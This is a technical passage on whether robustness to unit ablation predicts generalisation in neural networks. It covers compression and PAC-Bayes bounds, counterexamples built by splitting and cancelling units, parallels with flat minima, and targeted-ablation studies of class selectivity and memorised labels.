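Morcos and colleagues based their prediction on description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. A rule for telling ships from trucks takes the same number of bits however many photographs it covers, but a list of random labels gets longer with every photograph. A memorising network should therefore need more of its units, so removing units at random is more likely to harm its performance.

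Suppose two networks have 1,000 units each. The first depends on 50 of its units and the second on 500. If an experimenter removes ten random units from each network, the chance of removing at least one that the network depends on is about 40% for the first and 99.9% for the second.

Morcos and colleagues explicitly assume that the memorising network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity. If both networks were so large that they needed almost none of their units, random removal would rarely harm either. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits (50,000 × log₂ 10). The 1.6 million weights of the Inception-type network that memorised CIFAR-10 take up about 51 million bits at the usual 32 bits each, so a perfectly efficient memoriser would need only 0.3% of that space. Real networks probably store labels much less efficiently, but the argument does not include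 a way to calculate how much capacity they use.

The argument also assumes that losing a needed unit does about as much damage in both networks. Suppose the first network needs all 50 of its units for every answer, while each of the 500 units in the second stores the answers for a different 1/500 of the images. Removing ten random units would destroy the first network's rule 40% of the time. The second would lose about five needed units but only 1% of its answers, so the network with the rule would be far more fragile on average.

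A short description therefore helps only if the network has units to spare and spreads its rule over them. *When Neurons Fail* (2017) describes the extreme case of a network with the minimum number of units needed to approximate a function to a given accuracy, which by definition cannot lose any of them. Extra units let the network approximate the function more closely than necessary, which leaves room for some to fail.

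### Compression bounds

Description length also has a direct connection to generalisation. If *q* numbers describe a classifier and each has *r* possible values, there are only *r^q* possible classifiers. When the training set is large compared with *q*, it is unlikely that any of them fits it well by luck. A standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these classifiers satisfies:

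*true error ≤ training error + √((q ln r + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)*

Here *m* is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 numbers that can each take 16 values, the last term is 0.17. With 100,000 numbers it is 1.67, which makes the bound vacuous, because an error rate can't exceed 1. Most image classifiers have far more than 100,000 weights.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, avoid this problem by compressing a trained network *f* into a simpler one, *g*, and applying the counting argument to *g*:

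*true error of g ≤ margin error of f + O(√(q log r / m))*

The margin error is the share of training examples that *f* does not classify correctly by more than a chosen margin, and the O notation omits a constant factor. The margin is needed because compression shifts the scores slightly, which does not change the answer on examples with a large enough margin.

The compression works layer by layer. Before training, the researchers fix *k* random tables of +1s and −1s, each the same shape as the layer's weights. After training, they multiply each weight by the matching entry in a table and add up the products, which gives one sum per table. They store only these *k* sums. To rebuild the layer, they multiply each table by its sum and average the results. The tables do not count towards the description because they do not depend on the training data.

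The rebuilt weights differ from the originals by something close to random noise. If later layers damp this noise, a small *k* is enough. This is how stability to noise makes a network compressible, and it depends on how the activations line up with the weights. Trained weights amplify some directions much more than others. Real activations tend to lie along the amplified directions, while random noise spreads over all of them. Arora and colleagues measure this with the "layer cushion":

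*cushion = size of the layer's output / (size of its weights × size of its input)*

Size here means the square root of the sum of squares, and the cushion is the lowest value of this ratio over the training examples. The number of stored values is proportional to 1/cushion², so doubling a layer's cushion cuts that layer's contribution to the description to a quarter if nothing else changes.

In a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues injected noise a tenth as large as a layer's input and found that its effect shrank rapidly in later layers. For one late layer with 2.36 million weights, their formula gives about 23,000 effective parameters, or 1% of the total. For an early layer with 590,000 weights, it gives 3.5 million, almost six times the actual number. These figures leave out constants and some other factors, so they are useful only for comparing layers.

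They also compared two AlexNets that had both reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The one trained on true labels had 77.2% validation accuracy, and the one trained on shuffled labels had 9.9%. The network trained on true labels generalised better and, as the theory predicts, had larger cushions. This result agrees with the noise experiments of Morcos and colleagues, but it comes from only two networks.

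The theorem bounds the error of the compressed network, not the original. The two networks give similar scores on the training images but could disagree on new ones. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended the bounds to the original network.

Random ablation can itself compress a network. Suppose that, before training, an experimenter picks a random 10% of the units in each layer, and that the trained network still works with only those units. Only about 1% of the weights are then needed, because a weight between two layers is kept only if the units at both ends are kept. A network with 1.6 million weights would keep 16,000, and if rounding each of them to one of 16 values did no harm, the last term of the counting bound would be about 0.67. This guarantee is weak, and it requires much more robustness than most image classifiers have.

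### A PAC-Bayes bound for pruned networks

Kuhn and colleagues motivated prunability with a bound that refers directly to the share of weights a network can lose:

*average gap ≤ √( [ (1 − α)/2 × ‖w‖² + ln(m/δ) + ln c ] / [ 2(m − 1) ] )*

The symbols mean the following:

- The *average gap* is the true error minus the training error, averaged over many random prunings of the network.
- *α* is the share of weights dropped at random. It is the largest value tried that keeps the average training error within a set tolerance.
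- *‖w‖²* is the sum of the squares of all the trained weights.
- *m* is the number of training examples.
- *δ* is the accepted probability that the bound fails because the training set was unrepresentative.
- *c* is the number of values of α tried.

The formula adapts a result from *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013). A PAC-Bayes bound compares two random ways of generating a network, a "prior" fixed before seeing the data and a "posterior" that depends on training. The more they differ, the higher the bound. In McAllester's version, both drop each weight with probability α and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the rest. The prior centres the remaining weights on zero, while the posterior centres them on their trained values.

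A dropped weight is zero in both cases, so it adds nothing to the difference. A remaining weight *wᵢ* adds *wᵢ²*/2. A share 1 − α of the weights remains on average, which gives the first term of the formula. McAllester's bound requires choosing α before seeing the data. Kuhn and colleagues search for α afterwards, and the term ln *c* accounts for that search.

Take a network with ‖w‖² = 10,000 and 50,000 training examples, with δ = 0.05 and ten values of α tried. If it can lose half its weights, the bound is:

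*√((2,500 + 13.8 + 2.3) / 99,998) ≈ 0.16*

If it can lose 90% of them, the first term falls from 2,500 to 500 and the bound falls to about 0.07. The average pruned network's error on new data would then be at most 7 percentage points above its training error.

This guarantee applies to the average pruned network, not the original one. Kuhn and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound is vacuous for many large networks. In the example with half the weights dropped, the bound reaches 1 once ‖w‖² is about 400,000.

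The noise makes the condition on training error much harder to meet. If the network in the example has a million weights, a typical weight is about 0.1, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise. Few networks would still fit their training data after that much noise was added. The prunability that Kuhn and colleagues measured differs from the quantity in the bound because they added no noise and, in their main version, removed the smallest weights rather than random ones.

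The difference between dropping weights and dropping units matters less, because the derivation does not require the weights to drop out independently. The same formula would hold for dropping all of a unit's outgoing weights together. With the noise added, this would give a bound for random unit ablation.

### Splitting units into copies

Replacing one hidden unit with *r* copies can change how well a network tolerates ablation without changing any of its outputs. Each copy has the same incoming weights as the original, and so the same activation, but its outgoing weights are divided by *r*. Together, the copies pass on exactly what the original did.

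*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) uses this construction to enlarge trained networks, copying whole channels in convolutional layers. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies it to language models. Before further training, the wider network gives the same output as the original for every input, so the two have the same training error, test error and generalisation gap.

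Its response to ablation is different. For a given input, let *z* be the amount that the original unit contributes to a unit in the next layer, and suppose each unit is ablated independently with probability *p*. The original contributes *z* with probability 1 − *p* and nothing otherwise, so its contribution has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*z*². Each copy contributes *z*/*r* or nothing, and the variances of independent contributions add up:

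*variance after splitting = r × p(1 − p) × (z/r)² = p(1 − p)z² / r*

Splitting therefore divides the variance by *r*. When *p* is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5*z* for a single unit, 0.1*z* for 25 copies and 0.05*z* for 100.

The average contribution is (1 − *p*)*z* in both cases, so splitting removes the randomness but not the overall shrinkage. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants that units add to their sums), shrinking all contributions equally multiplies every class score by the same factor, which doesn't change the answer. With enough copies of every unit, such a network would give almost exactly the same answers after losing half its units, or even 90%.

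If an experimenter did this to a network trained on fully shuffled labels, the network would keep its training accuracy through most of the ablation test, while its test accuracy stayed at chance. The noise test would not detect the memorisation either, because independent noise in the copies also averages out.

Dropout can reward this kind of splitting, as Cavazza, Lane and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization*, proved for a simpler model. Matrix factorisation approximates a table of numbers by a product *UVᵀ*. It resembles a network with one hidden layer and no ReLU, in which each column of *U*, together with the matching column of *V*, acts as a unit. Training it with dropout is on average the same as training without dropout but adding this penalty:

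*(1 − θ)/θ × sum over units of ‖uₖ‖²‖vₖ‖²*

Here θ is the probability of keeping a unit, and *uₖ* and *vₖ* are the two columns for unit *k*. Duplicating every unit and dividing all the columns by √2 leaves the product unchanged but halves the penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. A fixed dropout rate therefore favours more copies instead of a simpler solution. Cavazza and colleagues propose increasing the dropout rate with the number of units to counteract this.

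### Adding units that cancel out

A network can also become more fragile without changing its answers. If two units are added with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of +*c* and −*c*, their contributions cancel on every input. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case of "zero-type" neurons, which are groups of units with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero.

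Removing only one unit of the pair shifts the next layer's sum by *c* times that unit's activation. Since *c* can be any number, the shift can be arbitrarily large whenever the unit is active. Suppose both units are active on every image, and one strongly favours "cat" over "ship" while the other does the opposite. Removing the unit that favours "cat" would make the network call every image a ship, and removing the other would make it call every image a cat.

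If each unit is ablated with probability *p*, the chance of losing exactly one of the pair is 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 2% when *p* is 1%. With 100 such pairs, the chance that at least one pair loses exactly one unit is about 86%. A network that generalises very well could therefore fail the ablation test when only about 1% of its units are ablated.

Ablation robustness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, since a network with cancelling pairs can generalise without being robust, and a split network can be robust without generalising. These counterexamples rule out a law that holds for every possible set of weights, but the two properties could still be correlated among the networks that ordinary training produces.

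### Why the bounds still hold

The splitting construction makes a memorising network robust without contradicting the bounds, because the bounds depend on more than the share of units or weights that a network can lose.

The counting bound depends on how many numbers describe the compressed network. Splitting units into copies raises the share of units a network can lose, but a split network that loses 90% of its units and keeps at least one copy of each original unit still takes as many numbers to describe as the network before splitting. In the experiments of Kuhn and colleagues, the share of weights remaining predicted the generalisation gap, while the number remaining hardly did. The counting argument is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for their result.

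The PAC-Bayes bound depends on the size of the weights and the noise. With random labels in ten classes, the true error is 0.9. If the pruned, noisy versions of a memorising network still fitted the training data, their true error would exceed their training error by about 0.9 on average. Under the bound, with 50,000 examples and 90% of the weights dropped, this is possible only if the squared norm of the weights, ‖w‖², is at least about 1.6 million.

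Splitting a ReLU unit into *r* copies need not increase ‖w‖², because each copy's incoming and outgoing weights can both be divided by √*r*. But noise with a standard deviation of 1 disrupts these smaller weights more, so the network no longer fits its training data under the bound's conditions. The ordinary ablation test adds no such noise and does not account for weight size, so a high ablation AUC does not guarantee generalisation.

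### The parallel with flat minima

A similar problem had already arisen in research on flat minima. Many researchers have proposed that networks at flat minima, which tolerate small changes to their weights, generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can change drastically without any change in the network's outputs.

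Their method relies on a property of ReLUs: multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. An experimenter can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights by *k* and divide its outgoing weights by *k* without affecting the network's output. (Any bias in the unit has to be multiplied by *k* too.)

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with an incoming weight *u* and an outgoing weight *a*. For an input of 1, it outputs *a* × *u*, and the correct output is 1. Both *u* = 1, *a* = 1 and *u* = 0.1, *a* = 10 give the correct output. Increasing *u* by 0.1 changes the output to 1.1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the squared error rises to 0.01 in the first and 1 in the second. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses a measure that, for a network with no training error, equals the average squared gradient of the output with respect to the weights.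 Here it equals *u*² + *a*², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

Dinh and colleagues proved that such rescaling can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp by curvature-based measures. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the surrounding region with nearly the same loss, all minima are equally flat because that volume is always infinite.

Ablation to zero avoids this objection. A rescaled unit has *k* times the activation and 1/*k* of the outgoing weight, so it contributes the same amount to the next layer as before, and setting it to zero removes that amount. The two networks therefore give identical answers whichever units are ablated, and have the same ablation AUC. Replacing each activation with its average also gives the same result in both networks, because the average grows by a factor of *k* too, but replacing activations with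 a fixed nonzero number would not.

Dinh and colleagues accepted that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. They objected to treating flatness as an explanation without specifying how to measure it. The splitting and cancelling constructions are a reason for the same caution about ablation.

One response has been to redefine flatness. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) measures it after removing the differences due to rescaling and reordering units, and proves links between this measure and generalisation. A similar correction is possible for ablation. Şimşek and colleagues show how to merge units that have identical incoming weights by adding their outgoing weights, and how to delete units whose outgoing weights are zero. Doing this before an ablation test would undo exact splitting and remove cancelling pairs,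 but it would miss copies that differ slightly, which are more likely in trained networks.

Even with a suitable definition, flatness may not determine generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that flatness implies generalisation in some settings, but found that some of the flattest networks in other settings did not generalise. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that none of the flat minima in its larger problems performed as well as the best sharp ones, which it linked to training on more data. Any theorem about ablation would probably also need assumptions about the data and architecture.

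### Which networks training produces

The constructions matter in practice only if training produces something like them. Training is unlikely to produce exact copies of units. Şimşek and colleagues proved that, if the loss is smooth and training moves in infinitely small steps, two units that start with different weights never become identical in finite time, though they can become more and more alike.

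Wide networks can gain much of the benefit of splitting without exact copies. Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, studied what happens when most units are removed from a wide trained network and the remaining ones are scaled up to compensate. For two-layer networks trained in small enough steps, the change in loss is at most proportional to:

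*√(log M / M)*

*M* is the number of units left, and the original number hardly matters. This limit is about seven times lower for the 10,000 units left after halving a network of 20,000 than for the 100 left after halving a network of 200. This is because the units of a very wide network behave like independent draws from the same distribution and the network's output is their average, so a smaller sample gives nearly the same output.

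Greater width can thus produce robustness by itself. But the proof assumes that training uses each example only once, so it does not cover networks that memorise a fixed training set. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) also derives limits on the damage from random unit failures in networks whose neighbouring units are similar. These limits apply to the difference between the damaged and intact networks' outputs, whether or not the intact network is right about new data.

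Cancelling pairs are less likely than approximate copies to remain after training. Weight decay shrinks large opposite weights because they do not improve the fit, and dropout penalises them whenever it switches off only one unit of the pair. Weight decay need not discourage copies, since splitting a ReLU unit need not increase the sum of squared weights, and dropout can encourage them. Among networks trained with these methods, robustness without generalisation should therefore be easier to find than extreme fragility in a network that generalises well.

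## Removing chosen units instead of random ones

Random ablation measures the average effect of losing units, so it can miss a few units on which a network depends heavily. If five of 1,000 units are essential, removing ten at random will miss all five about 95% of the time. Targeted ablation removes units or directions chosen for their importance or role. It can rank networks in the opposite order from random ablation, and it can show what particular units do.

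### Important directions

In their NMF test, Collins and colleagues keep the *k* patterns that best describe a layer's activations and discard the rest. They also tried the opposite, removing those patterns and passing only the remainder to the next layer:

*remainder = A − UV*

They did the same with PCA. Networks trained without randomised labels had been the most robust to random ablation, but they were the most vulnerable to losing their main NMF or PCA directions. (One figure caption in the paper states the reverse, but it contradicts the text and the random ablation results.)

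The same structure can produce both results. Suppose a layer has 100 units, and every image of a ship produces the same pattern of activation, spread evenly over all of them. If the next layer sums these activations to score "ship", losing 30 random units lowers the score by 30%, which may not change the answer. Removing the pattern, which is a single direction in activation space, removes the whole score.

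A memorising network may use a different pattern for each ship, so removing the strongest one would leave most of the others intact. Random ablation may do more harm here because the patterns overlap. A layer with 512 units can hold at most 512 patterns at right angles to each other, so a network that memorises thousands of images has to balance the overlaps to give each image its own label, and removing units would upset that balance.

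However, removing the same number of main directions removes a larger share of the activation from a network whose activation is concentrated in fewer directions. Removing equal shares of activation would test whether such a network is also more sensitive to a given amount of damage.

These results limit what can be concluded from the original ablation experiments. Morcos and colleagues tested only random units and random noise, which seldom line up with a network's main directions. Their evidence supports the claim that networks that generalise rely less on randomly chosen directions, but not their broader conclusion about all single directions, which by their definition include weighted mixtures of units. Zhao and Zhang's results fit the narrower claim, since their better networks lost the ability to recognise a class sooner when the most active units were removed first.

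Collins and colleagues saw a similar dependence on a few directions in VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet with its original labels. They took 50 training images from each of 50 classes and altered the activations in the three deepest convolutional layers. Removing the NMF directions greatly reduced accuracy, especially when all the images in a batch came from one class. Keeping only a few directions raised accuracy on single-class batches above that of the intact network. This probably helped by making the activations for unusual images more like those for the rest of their class. The method requires grouping the images by class beforehand, so it is not a practical way to improve a classifier.

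### Class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues also used the class selectivity index described earlier to test whether networks depend most on the units that respond mainly to one class. They ablated units one at a time in networks trained on true labels and measured how much the test loss rose.

In the MNIST network, a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it had a Spearman correlation of only 0.095, and removing many highly selective units did little harm. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

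A unit's importance may still be predictable, since earlier research on pruning found that the total size of a filter's weights predicts the damage from removing it. Morcos and colleagues found that this total was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, showed that whether selective units matter more can depend on whether researchers rank units across the whole network or within each layer. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, and averaged results over 35 to 50 networks per setting. They ranked units by selectivity or by how much information they carried about the class, then ablated them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. Neither measure predicted importance well when they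 ranked all of a network's units together, as Morcos and colleagues had found. When they ranked each layer separately in ReLU networks, the more selective and informative units were more important.

Amjad and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Here is an invented example with two units in each of two layers:

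| Unit | Selectivity | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layer, unit 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Early layer, unit 2 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Late layer, unit 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Late layer, unit 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

In both layers, removing the more selective unit does more damage. Across all four units, though, the correlation between selectivity and damage is about −0.57, because the late units are more selective and removing them does less damage. Morcos and colleagues found both of these differences between early and late layers in their networks.

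Pooling cannot explain why Morcos and colleagues found no relationship *within* the later layers. Amjad and colleagues point to redundancy, which is why they ablated units cumulatively. If five units all help to recognise ships, removing any one of them may have no effect, even though removing all five would seriously impair recognition. An experimenter who removed them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none matters.

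Leavitt and Morcos later made the same criticism of single-unit ablation. They added that it tests only how removing a unit affects a network that learned with that unit in place, not whether the network needed selective units to learn the task. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating selective units does more damage early in training than later, so these units may matter more for learning the task than for performing it after training.

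### Damage to individual classes

Removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of place and removed one unit at a time. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

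When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

*overall drop = sum of class drops / number of classes*

The youth hostel and bedroom classes lost 38 points between them, but this is only 0.1 points when averaged over all 365 classes, and small gains in other classes can offset it.

The two measures can therefore rank units in opposite orders. Suppose there are 100 classes, and that removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 20 points, while removing another lowers accuracy on every class by 0.5 points. Overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The selective unit looks less important by overall accuracy, although one class depends on it heavily. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in their network. The more selective a unit was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, in agreement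 with Morcos and colleagues, but the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class.

Averaging hides much less when there are only ten classes, because a 20-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by 2 points. Averaging therefore explains the ImageNet result of Morcos and colleagues better than their MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, where redundancy and differences between layers probably matter more.

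With 365 classes, the worst-affected class will always show some damage, even by chance. To account for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units. Removing these did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing single units, so the specialisation is real. They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would be damaged most by removing that unit. In networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for guessing.

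Zhou and colleagues then removed several units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a particular class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random units instead made almost no difference. A network can therefore look very robust under random ablation even though removing a handful of chosen units can badly reduce its accuracy on any one class.

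Adding dropout to the fifth convolutional layer greatly reduced the damage that removing a single unit from that layer could do to any class, and batch normalisation also reduced it. But the network with dropout was 2 points less accurate than the original, and the one with batch normalisation was about equally accurate, so spreading class information over more units did not improve generalisation here.

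Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, compared class-specific and random units in an audio model. The model had 12 layers of 3,072 units and had learned to fill in hidden parts of sound recordings without class labels. For each type of sound, the researchers looked for units that were often active for that type but for few others. They then switched off some of these units and tested a simple classifier that used the model's output.

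On recordings of acted emotions, 22 of the model's units (about 0.06%) were specific to both anger and happiness. Switching them off lowered accuracy on these two emotions and changed it only slightly on the others. Switching off 22 random units had smaller, scattered effects.

For music, by contrast, the main effect of switching off 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz was better accuracy on country and pop. Random removal had no effect. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that the classifier had relied too much on these units. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar in language models, where removing the most influential units in one layer improved performance on new kinds of data.

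Random units may also be too weak a control. Kawamura and colleagues chose class-specific units partly because they were often active, and setting an active unit to zero changes more than doing the same to one that is usually off. A stricter control would use units that are equally active but not specific to the class.

### Single training examples

Targeted ablation can also test how many units a network needs for a single answer. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to wrong ones. They took 1,000 correctly labelled and 1,000 mislabelled training images and counted how many channels they had to switch off before the network stopped giving each image the label it had learned. For each image, the search works as follows:

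1. Use gradients to estimate how much each channel affects the loss on that image, and subtract its effect on the average loss over a random batch of training images.
2. Set the channel with the highest score to zero.
3. Repeat until the prediction changes.

The subtraction favours channels that matter for this image but not for others. Without it, the search could change the answer by breaking the network. Maini and colleagues also added random noise to the image and averaged the network's output over five noisy versions, because tiny changes can sometimes flip a classifier's answer and the search might have exploited this. They averaged each count over more than 30 runs.

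On average, it took 5.1 channel removals to change the answer for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. More than 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10 points higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. This difference is hard to interpret, because removing a third as many channels should do less damage anyway. Comparing accuracy after equal numbers of removals would be fairer.

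Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of units, scattered over several layers, are responsible for memorisation. But smaller margins could produce the same counts. If a picture of a ship is labelled "frog", most of what the network has learned about ships still favours "ship", so the score for "frog" may be only slightly higher than the score for "ship". Removing a few units would then be enough to change the answer. As described earlier, Banburski and colleagues found smaller normalised margins in a network trained on random labels.

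The search could also widen the gap. Channels that help the network recognise one ship probably help it recognise others, so the subtraction in the first step makes the search avoid them, but it doesn't do the same for channels behind a wrong label. Comparing correctly labelled and mislabelled images with equal margins, with and without the subtraction, would show how much of the gap remains. The margin explanation may not apply to language models, since *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found margins roughly four times larger on memorised sequences than on others.

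Removing five channels may change an answer even if other parts of the network also store it. In another experiment, Maini and colleagues reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers fixed. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to produce those labels.

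We can also infer little about random ablation from the count of 5.1. If an experimenter removes 10% of channels at random, the chance of removing all of a given set of five is about one in 100,000. So when random ablation makes a network forget a wrong label, the cause is more likely to be the combined effect of losing many other channels.

### Assigning memorisation to particular units

Maini and colleagues then designed a training method, example-tied dropout, to confine memorisation to units chosen in advance. A fixed share of the channels in each layer stays on throughout training. The method assigns each training image a small set of the remaining channels and switches those channels on only when the network trains on that image. After training, the method switches off every channel outside the fixed share.

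The permanent channels have to work for every image, so storing one image's wrong label in them would interfere with the others. The image's own channels can store that label with much less interference. Maini and colleagues tested the method with 10% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They measured accuracy on the mislabelled images against the wrong labels, so low accuracy after removal means that the network no longer reproduces those labels.

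| Dataset | Memorisation channels | Correctly labelled training images | Mislabelled training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | On | 99.9% | 99.3% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Off | 90.8% | 3.1% | 82.7% |
| MNIST | On | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | Off | 99.2% | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | On | 99.9% | 99.6% | 89.5% |
| SVHN | Off | 95.8% | 1.4% | 89.6% |

The 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what a network would score if it had never learned the wrong labels. Such a network would misclassify about 17% of images, and if it spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match the assigned wrong label about 2% of the time.

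Removing the memorisation channels also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on correctly labelled training images by 9 points. Most of the images it then got wrong were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorised them too. Keeping more channels permanently active made this drop smaller, but the network also retained slightly more of the wrong labels.

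Using fewer units does not by itself prevent memorisation. Networks trained with ordinary dropout, or with most of their weights removed, still learned over 99% of the wrong labels. Example-tied dropout forces a network to use separate units for memorising and generalising, so its success does not show that ordinary training separates them.

### Rules and exceptions in arithmetic

Modular addition provides a better test of whether units specialise without being forced to, because researchers know what the weights look like in a network that has learned the rule. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 hidden units on half of all possible sums modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels corrupted. The network memorised the corrupted labels and still got nearly all the test sums right.

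To measure how closely each unit's weights follow the wave pattern described earlier, Doshi and colleagues split them into frequencies and calculated the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If *sⱼ* is the strength of frequency *j*, then:

*IPR = (sum of sⱼ⁴) / (sum of sⱼ²)²*

The ratio ranges from 1/97, when all frequencies are equally strong, to 1, when there is only one. Each unit's value is the average ratio over its three sets of weights, one for each input number and one for the output. The units fell into two groups, one with high values and one with low.

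The researchers then removed units one at a time. When they started with the least periodic units, accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell, while accuracy on the test sums and the uncorrupted training sums stayed high. When they started with the most periodic units, the network lost the rule but still reproduced the corrupted labels.

Testing both orders matters because the first experiment alone could not rule out that memorised answers are easier to disrupt than the rule, whichever units the researchers remove. If that were so, removing periodic units would not have damaged the rule and left the memorised answers intact.

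Solutions based on the rule also have more redundancy than memorised ones. Doshi and colleagues point out that addition modulo 97 requires at most 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 units can have about ten units for each. If an experimenter removes half of the units at random, the chance of losing all ten units for a particular frequency is about one in 1,000. Doshi and colleagues argue that this redundancy makes solutions based on the rule more robust to dropout. Losing some units for a frequency still weakens the calculation, because the answer comes from all the periodic units together.

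Dropout and weight decay made more of the units periodic and reduced memorisation. Batch normalisation left the non-periodic units in place but reduced their influence on the output. A count of memorising units can therefore be misleading without a measure of how strongly each one affects the output.

Liu and Lu found a less clear division in ReLU networks trained with more of the labels corrupted. They recovered the rule almost perfectly from a network trained with 80% wrong labels by keeping only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, but selecting whole units helped much less.

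They ranked units by IPR or by "strength", an estimate of the largest contribution a unit could make to any output, and kept however many top-ranked units gave the best accuracy on separate validation sums. The two rankings were similar for addition and worked about equally well. Selection improved test accuracy when label noise was light, but when noise was heavy it recovered only part of the accuracy that filtering did.

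Combining the methods, by selecting units first and then filtering their frequencies, still did worse than filtering the whole network, so the discarded units must have held useful parts of the rule. When a unit serves both the rule and the memorised labels, removing it loses both, whereas filtering keeps the wave that carries the rule.

The two studies are compatible. Doshi and colleagues used less label noise and a squared activation function instead of a ReLU. Their network also started with nearly perfect test accuracy, so removing the non-periodic units could have removed some useful information without causing more errors on the test sums.

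Liu and Lu also tried filtering on a transformer trained on modular addition with some wrong labels. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output weights reduced accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8%. But this filtering requires knowing that the rule is periodic, and no comparable description exists for recognising a ship in a photograph.

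### Sensitive directions in the weights

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) used a method that does not require knowing the rule. Fisher information measures how much a network's predicted probabilities change when its weights change slightly. For each layer, the researchers found the directions in weight space with the largest effect on the predictions, averaged over many examples. They kept the part of the trained weights that lay along the top *k* directions and set the rest to zero.

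Averaging over examples should favour what they have in common. A combination of weights that helps the network recognise all ships has a large average effect because it affects thousands of predictions, whereas the effect of a combination that matters for only one memorised image is divided by the number of examples.

To test this, Bernstein and colleagues added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a 20-layer residual network until it fitted all the images. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, accuracy on normal images was close to its maximum, but the network gave fewer than 30% of the noise images the labels it was trained on. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so this method could not separate the two there.

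Wrong labels on normal photographs were harder to isolate. With 10% of labels wrong, keeping the top directions in the first layer reduced memorisation only partly, although the network gave many mislabelled images their true labels again. In a later convolutional layer, the separation was clear when the researchers calculated the directions from correctly labelled images alone, but much weaker when they included the mislabelled ones. In practice, someone trying to remove memorised errors may not know which labels are wrong.

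Bernstein and colleagues also removed the most sensitive directions for one image at a time. Removing nine directions for a normal image lowered test accuracy only from 84.3% to 83.1%. But removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6%. Memorised images can therefore share directions, so removing the directions for one may also reduce accuracy on others.

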